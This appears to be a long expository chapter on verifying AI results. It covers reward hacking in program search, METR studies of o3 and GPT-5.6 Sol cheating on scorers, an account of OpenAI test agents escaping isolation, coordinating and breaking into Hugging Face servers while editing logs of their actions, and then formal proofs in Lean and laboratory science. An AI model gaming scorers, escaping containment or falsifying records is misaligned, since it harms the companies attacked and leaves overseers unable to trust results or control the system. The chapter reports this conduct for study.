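A small calculation shows how quickly searching makes a rare fault likely. Suppose 1% of all the programs a system might write exploit the scorer, and that these always outscore honest programs. The system writes *n* programs independently and submits the one with the highest score. Each program is honest with probability 0.99, so all *n* are honest with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of submitting an exploit is therefore:

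1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose also that honest programs' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that the operator can buy a filter that removes 90% of exploits and no honest programs.

| Programs tried | Chance of submitting an exploit | Average score of the best honest program | Chance of submitting an exploit with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 91 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99 | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 99.8 | 39% |
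| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99.98 | 99% |

Searching 500 programs instead of 100 raises the score of the best program that does the task by less than one point, and it makes an exploit nearly certain instead of likely. The filter is worth having, but making the search ten times as long cancels its benefit.

Exploits do not always outscore solutions that do the task, and when they don't, the search may not select them. But evolution and reinforcement learning build on whatever scored well before instead of drawing candidates independently, so one exploit can spread. In one experiment on automatic program repair, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scorer then gave every candidate a perfect score. Proposals to reduce the pressure toward exploits include quantilizers, which choose at random from the better candidates, and MONA, which keeps later rewards from reinforcing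 earlier steps.

### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scorers, such as programming problems with tests. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, and that behavior can persist after training, when it no longer earns a reward.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found many cases in which OpenAI's model o3 tried to score well without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) puts the rate at 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies about 30%. On one RE-Bench problem, every run included an attempt. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have made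 faults easier to find, or because the tasks may be harder. In one case, METR asked for a fast program to do a numerical calculation, and o3 wrote one that returned the answer the scorer had already worked out for comparison and stopped the scorer from timing it properly.

In most of the older cases, the program had no notion of what its makers wanted, but that can't be said of o3. When METR asked it whether that plan followed the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR had also paid people to score as well as they could on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

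These rates may be too low. METR flagged suspicious runs in two ways, by looking for unusually high scores and by having a second model read the transcripts, and people then reviewed the flagged runs. On one set of runs by an earlier model, the two methods together found five cases but overlapped on only two.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) investigated the cause by testing models in eight situations where they could score well by doing something the user would not want. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and the model had information that the scorer checked only for an answer in the right format. Inventing a summary for the empty file counted as gaming the task. Every model tested gamed the task in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude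 models least often, though developers have since replaced all three.

In all four pairs of models compared, the model from after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems gamed its tasks more often than the one from before, by between 32% and 170%. On average, gaming rose by 301% in programming tasks and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that models had learned it from programming problems. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the models without this training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

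Developers can reduce these rates. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its newly released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both 65% less likely than their predecessor to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. Such a reduction is an improvement only if the remaining cases are no harder to detect. METR warns that penalising every hack a monitor catches also rewards the hacks the monitor misses, and suggests fixing the fault in the scorer instead.

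### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make it hard to measure a model's capability. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the successes and failures.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model had, for example, extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

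| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model does ten runs on tasks of about the same length, completing three honestly, failing three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the scoring rule, tasks of that length could therefore be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or well within it.

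None of the three treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a fault in METR's software. Leaving the cheating runs out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond what METR trusts its tasks to measure. METR therefore called none of the numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that someone who saw only the first number would rank Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

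METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the general trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. This judgement is reasonable but weaker than a measurement, particularly if cheating affected those scores too. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

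METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect worse ones. Within weeks, agents in OpenAI's own tests did something much worse, and the company took days to notice.

### The Hugging Face incident

An ordinary reward hack spoils a test result, but in July 2026 agents trying to pass a test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

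OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task asks an agent to exploit a security flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure its models' capabilities, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution.

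The agents escaped their isolation and began leaving one another messages. About 1,200 of them took part, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems, and took a limited amount of private data. Sol agents copied some private test data to a public page. Other agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

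The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs, and OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The off switch worked, but as in Wiener's example, nobody realised in time that they should use it.

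*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the text the models wrote as they reasoned. Within four hours the agents had a general method for producing flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer might reject a flag obtained by cheating. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that might be useful later. Before this investigation, the agents appeared to have broken in to steal the answers, and Fortune (2026) reported it that way in July.

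The version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators seldom found agents trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. They have good evidence of motive because the same reason appeared in many separate transcripts, though a model's written reasoning may omit some of what drives its actions. They covered only the week from 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

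OpenAI delayed major training runs while it changed its procedures. It is separating its test systems more strictly from one another and from the internet. Software must now monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and it is using more scorers that consider how a model did a task as well as whether it finished.

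Before July, OpenAI monitored much of its other work but not these tests. It says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company reached this conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly those instructions ruled out what the agents did.

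### Unexpected and unacceptable solutions

Surprise is a poor guide to whether anyone should accept a solution. Lehman and colleagues describe researchers who wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. The researchers had a program search for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, including no contact by any foot, which they assumed was impossible. The program found a gait in which the simulated robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows, an unexpected but legitimate answer. In another project, simulated evolution designed a lens system that met every formal requirement and beat the best published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

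The optical designers would have ruled out such a lens if they had thought of it. Besides scoring solutions, evaluators therefore need to state beforehand, as fully as they can, what else a solution must satisfy. They also need someone who knows the field well enough to recognise a requirement that everyone forgot to state.

Anyone who looked at the finished lens design could see the fault. The flags from ExploitGym were correct, but the way the agents got them was wrong. Whether this matters depends on what the operator wants the answer for. Someone who just needs the factors of 8,051 can use 83 and 97 even if a pupil copied them from a neighbour, but the copied answer doesn't show a teacher whether the pupil can factor numbers. Tests of AI systems are like the teacher's question, because they are meant to predict what a system will do on other tasks. An operator who only wants the answer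 may still care how the system got it if the system did damage along the way.

To judge how a system reached its result, evaluators need a record of its actions that it cannot change. The ExploitGym agents tried to edit records of their own actions. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent had made a command appear to give a false result, although Greenblatt describes the cases they saw as obvious trials. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to find out after a serious incident whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. That requires access to the developer's training data.

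Even a full record of a model's work may not show why it broke a rule. In one task, METR told models to use only a small set of operations, and they often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether this was a strategy for scoring well or the models had lost track of the instruction. The scorer did not always detect the violations, and the programs often scored very well. The reason matters for predicting what a model will do next, because a clearer reminder might fix forgetfulness but would probably not fix a learned strategy.

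Testing a system under new conditions can reveal problems that its record does not show. Thompson's circuit would have failed on a second chip, and random inputs exposed many of Ofria's organisms. Evaluators should keep some of these conditions out of the search altogether, because a search that gets feedback from every test can find systems that pass them all without doing the task.

They can also let the system admit that it cannot complete a task. In one situation that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a programming problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. A model that could only submit code had to choose between a low score and a wrong program. When the researchers let models withdraw from tasks they could not complete, or told them explicitly not to exploit the fault, gaming fell substantially, but some models still did it.

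## Mathematics: new proofs checked by machine

A wrong program can pass every case in a faulty test, because the test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A mathematical proof must meet a stricter standard, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who has checked every step knows that the conclusion follows, even if they could never have found the proof. If the proof spells out every step, a small computer program can do the checking. People can then let an AI search as widely as their resources allow and keep only the proofs that pass. Mathematics therefore comes closer than any other field to combining new results with firm control over errors.

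### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the proof assistant that Claude Code used for the Axon compiler, combines a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with software that checks them. The *kernel*, the part that checks whether a proof is valid, has only a few thousand lines of code, so an expert can read all of it. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel accepts the object only if it has the right type, much as a compiler rejects a program that supplies a word where a number belongs.

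A small theorem shows what the kernel has to check. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, and it defines addition by two rules:

- *a* + 0 = *a*
- *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1

The first rule says that adding 0 on the right changes nothing. Proving the same for the left, so that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n*, takes an argument by induction:

1. If *n* is 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0.
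2. Suppose that 0 + *k* = *k* for some number *k*. The second rule gives 0 + (*k* + 1) = (0 + *k*) + 1, which equals *k* + 1.
3. The statement therefore holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. By the rule of induction, it holds for every natural number.

Users rarely write out the full proof. They type short commands called tactics, such as one that sets up an induction, and these construct the proof for them. Some tactics are long, complicated programs that may contain mistakes. The kernel checks the finished proof, so as long as the kernel is correct, those mistakes cannot make it accept a false theorem. For the same reason, it does not matter whether a person, a random search or an AI produced the proof.

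An AI rewarded for finished proofs might try to avoid the kernel's checks. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step and add axioms, which need no proof. A submission could also change a definition so that the theorem means something easier to prove. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of open problems for testing AI, uses a checker called Comparator to prevent all three. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement in Epoch's own copy, uses only permitted axioms, and passes when the kernel checks it again in a separate container without network access. Epoch still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the container. It concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false proofs to get through only very rarely.

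### The Robbins conjecture

Computers were finding new proofs well before language models existed. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked a question about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) for "not *x*". Robbins conjectured that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three. Two say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is:

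*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

This equation is easy to check for true and false statements. If *x* is true, both inner sums are true, so their negations are false and the whole expression is true. If *x* is false, one of the inner sums is false, so its negation is true and the whole expression is false. The hard part is showing that the three laws imply all the others, such as *n*(*n*(*x*)) = *x*. Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the problem without solving it.

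William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois wrote EQP, a program that derived new equations by replacing expressions with equal ones and discarded equations that grew too long. In October 1996, after about eight days of searching, it found a proof. Steve Winker had already made the task easier by showing that it was enough to prove there are two elements *c* and *d* with *n*(*c* + *d*) = *n*(*c*), which EQP did.

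McCune had fixed the starting equations, the target and the permitted kinds of step, and left the choice of steps to EQP. The finished derivation was short enough for people to check line by line, although it gave them little idea of why the result was true. The mathematician Louis Kauffman later rewrote it in a notation he found easier to understand.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

EQP searched by a strategy that McCune had written. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned its strategy with the kernel as its judge:

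1. A language model translated about a million written problems into tens of millions of Lean statements.
2. A neural network proposed tactics for proving or disproving each statement, and a tree search like AlphaZero's tried combinations of them.
3. The kernel accepted or rejected each attempt, and further training made the network more likely to propose the tactics in accepted proofs.

Bad translations did little harm in training, because a proof of the wrong statement was still good practice.

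DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Experts translated the problems into formal statements by hand, since a proof of the wrong statement would have scored no points. AlphaProof solved three, including the last problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate program for geometry solved a fourth. Together the two programs scored one point below a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days and contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

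In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on Olympiad problems with proofs in ordinary prose. Those problems have known answers. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues have since tested formal proof search on open problems, because they consider language models otherwise too unreliable for much research.

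AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better constructions instead of proofs. A language model edits a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further edits. In one result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The obvious method needs 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

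Anyone can verify this result by multiplying out the 48 products and checking that they combine to give all 16 entries. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved on it with a method that also needs 48 multiplications but no complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve's evaluators are easier to fool than Lean's kernel because somebody has to write a new evaluator for each problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems with colleagues in 2025, reported that it exploited evaluators with loose numerical checks. The matrix result doesn't have this weakness because its final check is exact algebra.

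### Open problems in 2026

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, of widely varying difficulty. For Epoch's test, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. All were open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked five AI models to prove or disprove every problem in Lean. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours.

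A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. It solved three more with bigger budgets and repeated attempts, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. Epoch concluded in September that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon.

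One of the three extra solutions settled the first problem on Bloom's website. Erdős considered sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is one example, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another, whose largest number is smaller. He asked whether the largest number in a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved in two of four attempts that it need not be.

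The count has risen quickly since then. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them through a single release by OpenAI. In about seven weeks, that release and two other announcements by the company covered far more mathematics than anyone could check:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Lean proof published with a written one |
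| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| 26 October | Proofs about the Kakeya conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory | Five physicists endorsed the Yang–Mills result on 10 November |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow obeying these equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents and found a shrinking vortex that does this under a smooth external force, which is one of the answers the prize rules allow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took about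 88 hours to find the proof and Astra took another 17 to translate it into Lean.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Subtraction often causes a mismatch. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and its functions must return a value for every input, so Lean defines subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one to give 0. For example, 0 − 1 = 0.

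The familiar equation *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is therefore false in Lean's natural numbers when *a* is less than *b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5. An AI's failure to prove this equation would at least alert someone to the problem. The convention is more dangerous when it makes a false claim provable. In ordinary arithmetic, *n* − *n*² is −2 when *n* is 2. But a user who forgets to specify integers can prove in Lean that *n* − *n*² = 0 for every natural number, because *n*² is never smaller than *n*.

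Default values can also hide the fact that an object does not exist. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines a number as the smallest *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always works. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the kernel accepts theorems about this nonexistent number.

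Mistakes like these can spoil a whole project. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines that passed the checks. For one of the books, it said it had translated 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through those translations and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check the meaning of the translations. By contrast, Epoch took 50 of its Erdős statements from a public library, had an AI translate the rest, and asked Bloom to review each of the AI's translations.

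Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can decide, for every mathematical text, whether the text makes sense and so has a faithful translation, and that this problem is harder than Turing's halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out a method that works in all cases but does not prevent a person from checking a particular statement. Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking the proof, since the statement may be ten lines long and the proof a million.

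Some statements are long, though. The Yang–Mills problem is to find a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Stating it in Lean requires defining what would count as a foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI asked five outside physicists to compare the Lean version with the original problem, and that they were satisfied. They checked only the first half of the prize problem, because the proof does not cover the second. Their judgement is good evidence, but it relies on the same kind of expert reading that formal proof was supposed to reduce.

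### A written proof that differs from the checked one

OpenAI published two versions of its Navier–Stokes proof, a paper for people to read and a Lean file for the kernel to check. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean file does not confirm the paper's proof, because the two differ in important steps. For example, to control *m* derivatives of one function, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the Lean file needs *m* + 5. The Lean result is therefore weaker, because it assumes more. Elsewhere the Lean file proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument.

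The researchers give a school-level example of how this can happen. Suppose someone tries to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1 by factoring it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the original gives 1. When the researchers asked Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean file as support for the written argument would have believed a false factorisation.

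An AI that must revise its proof until the kernel accepts it has more reason to replace a broken argument than to preserve it. This makes it better at proving theorems but worse at checking papers. The finding does not refute OpenAI's main claim. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean file establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

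If a written proof and its formal version differ, a machine has checked only the formal one, and the written one still needs referees. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new type checker, proposes giving each notion and lemma in the written proof a named counterpart in the formal one, to make the two easier to compare. The written proof would have to be longer than usual, and the arguments could still differ even if every name matched.

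### Proofs that people cannot read

Formal proofs are often much longer than written ones because every result they rely on must also be in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long, and the Lean version is 1.2 million lines. The Yang–Mills proof has 1,147 pages in prose and about a million lines in Lean. OpenAI had not released the prose version when the five physicists endorsed the result, and they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

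How much this matters depends on why people wanted the proof. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true can use it without understanding the proof, but mathematicians usually want to understand it. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medalists, which called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. On that view, an AI that produces proofs nobody can follow does well on the proxy without achieving the goal. The complaint is fair, but a proof can also be a starting point for understanding, as the Robbins proof was for Kauffman. OpenAI says its unit-distance proof has already inspired further work.

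Checking a proof with the kernel also cannot establish whether the proof is novel or where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's own tools, and they accused the company of using their ideas. OpenAI denies it.

### Seven hundred papers and few referees

Proofs without a Lean version need human readers, and OpenAI's October release created more work than those readers could do. The company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. A day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI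 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit found the flaws, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

A kernel would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument, so the case shows the value of formal proof. It also shows how an error spreads when a system writes papers that build on one another. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

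Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a more favorable view of the ones he read, which he thought cited other people's work better.

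Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This would have made little difference to the company and spared referees a great deal of work. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can judge how reliable the model is.

Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions are so specialised or go against what experts expected. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If they are right, those results lack a safeguard that the Erdős problems have. People stated the Erdős problems before any AI tried them, so a system could not choose a statement to suit a proof it already had.

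### What a correct proof can still affect

A wrong proof does much less immediate harm than a wrong prescription, but checking a proof does not control what the system does while looking for it. Lean would have accepted a valid Navier–Stokes proof even if the agents had broken into another company's computers to find it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Epoch limits this risk by running its models in containers without network access and giving them an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

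A correct result can also be dangerous in itself. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. If an AI found a fast factoring method and proved that it worked, the kernel would rightly accept the proof, and anyone who read it could start breaking that encryption. People would need to decide who may see such a result, which would require knowing what it implies.

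### How much formal proof can cover

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, raise a broader objection, that people can formally verify few of the outputs they want from powerful AI. They look for safe ways to use language models as predictors of text, and one of their worries is that a model may predict what a hostile AI would write. A kernel would be an excellent defence because it can confirm that a proof is valid whoever wrote it, but no kernel exists for checking a cancer treatment or a peace negotiation. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, made a similar point about OpenAI's results in August 2026, saying that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback that most real-world decisions lack (eWeek, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*).

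Part of the objection has weakened since 2023. Formal proof used to take so much expert labour that people reserved it for a few critical programs, such as CompCert and seL4. AI has greatly reduced that labour. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axon's proofs needed only one person supervising a coding agent. Software companies were already using these methods where errors are expensive. Amazon, for example, has proved in Lean that its model of Cedar, a language for rules about who may open which files, has certain security properties. It tests the working program against that model.

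In all these examples, somebody could define a correct result exactly. Making proofs easier to produce helps with tasks that have a specification but were too laborious to verify, which probably include a lot of important software. It does not help anyone specify good economic policy. The objection still holds for most of the uses Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

People can sometimes verify part of an output even when they cannot verify the whole. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a nursing rota. A program can prove that nobody works two shifts in a row and that every ward has at least three nurses at night. Someone who knows the wards has to judge whether three will be enough during a flu epidemic.

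## Laboratory science: new findings tested by experiment

To find out whether a molecule kills a bacterium, chemists can put the two together in a dish and see whether the bacterium grows. They have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, because a living cell is too complicated for them to calculate what every substance will do to it. An experiment can check a suggestion that nobody expected and nobody can explain, which makes laboratory science a promising use for unpredictable systems. But experiments cost money and often take days or weeks, and they show only what happened under the conditions the experimenters chose.

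### Blind prediction of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring it, for instance from the way a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays, can take years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well people can predict the shape from the order of the amino acids:

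1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have measured, or soon will, but have not published.
2. The organisers release the order of the amino acids, and entrants submit predicted shapes by a deadline.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shape.

To calculate the main score, the assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible. They then find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60, 80, 95 and 100 give a score of 83.75.

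In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 at CASP. John Moult, who helped to found CASP, considers a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. Few people disputed the result, because DeepMind could not have trained its program on the answers or picked a flattering score after seeing them. AlphaFold had learned from structures that experimenters had collected over decades, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised data.

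AlphaFold also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how accurate each part of its prediction is. A biologist who uses AlphaFold instead of doing an experiment needs these estimates because there is no measured structure to compare with the prediction. Jumper and colleagues, who built the program, tested the estimates in 2021 on more than 10,000 protein chains that it had not trained on. Where AlphaFold's confidence was 80, the fitted average for measured accuracy was about 79, although individual chains varied. Terwilliger and colleagues later compared predictions with X-ray data and found substantial errors even in some parts that AlphaFold had marked as highly reliable. A biologist designing a drug to fit one small pocket in a protein would still want to measure the pocket's structure.

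A structure measured in the laboratory can also be wrong. For one protein in the 2020 contest, the best prediction scored only 47. When researchers reanalysed the laboratory data using AlphaFold's model as a guide, they found signs that the reference structure was wrong.

### How a neural network found halicin

CASP's entrants predict shapes that somebody has already measured. In drug discovery nobody has the answer yet, so the experiment comes after the prediction. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere described a search of this kind:

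1. They exposed the bacterium *E. coli* to 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs and natural products. They counted a molecule as active if it cut growth by at least 80%, and 120 did.
2. They trained a neural network to predict this activity from a molecule's structure.
3. The network ranked about 6,000 other molecules that companies or researchers had studied as treatments for various diseases.
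4. The researchers tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing.
5. Among the 51, they looked for a molecule with low predicted toxicity and a structure unlike those of known antibiotics.

The researchers chose a compound previously investigated as a diabetes treatment and named it halicin. It killed several dangerous bacteria, including some that resist most existing drugs, but not *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *E. coli* did not become resistant to halicin in 30 days of exposure, but began to resist ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, within a few days.

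The team then infected wounds on mice with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resisted every antibiotic they had tried. After about a day of treatment with halicin ointment, five of six mice had no detectable bacteria in the wound, while untreated wounds had about 100 million per gram. Halicin also cleared a gut infection in mice faster than the standard drug metronidazole. Neither experiment shows that halicin is safe or effective in people.

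The network had predicted only that halicin would stop *E. coli* from growing. The researchers needed further experiments to learn that the drug works by disrupting the difference in acidity across the cell membrane, which bacteria use for energy. Halicin's effect on bacteria was a novel result by ordinary standards, though the molecule was not new and chemists knew that some other drugs with the same nitrothiazole group killed microbes.

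The team also tested the 63 molecules that the network had ranked lowest, and two of them were active. Few searches include this step, because researchers are reluctant to pay for tests that will probably fail. Without these tests, researchers learn how many of the system's suggestions are wrong but not how many good candidates it missed.

### The cost of wrong suggestions

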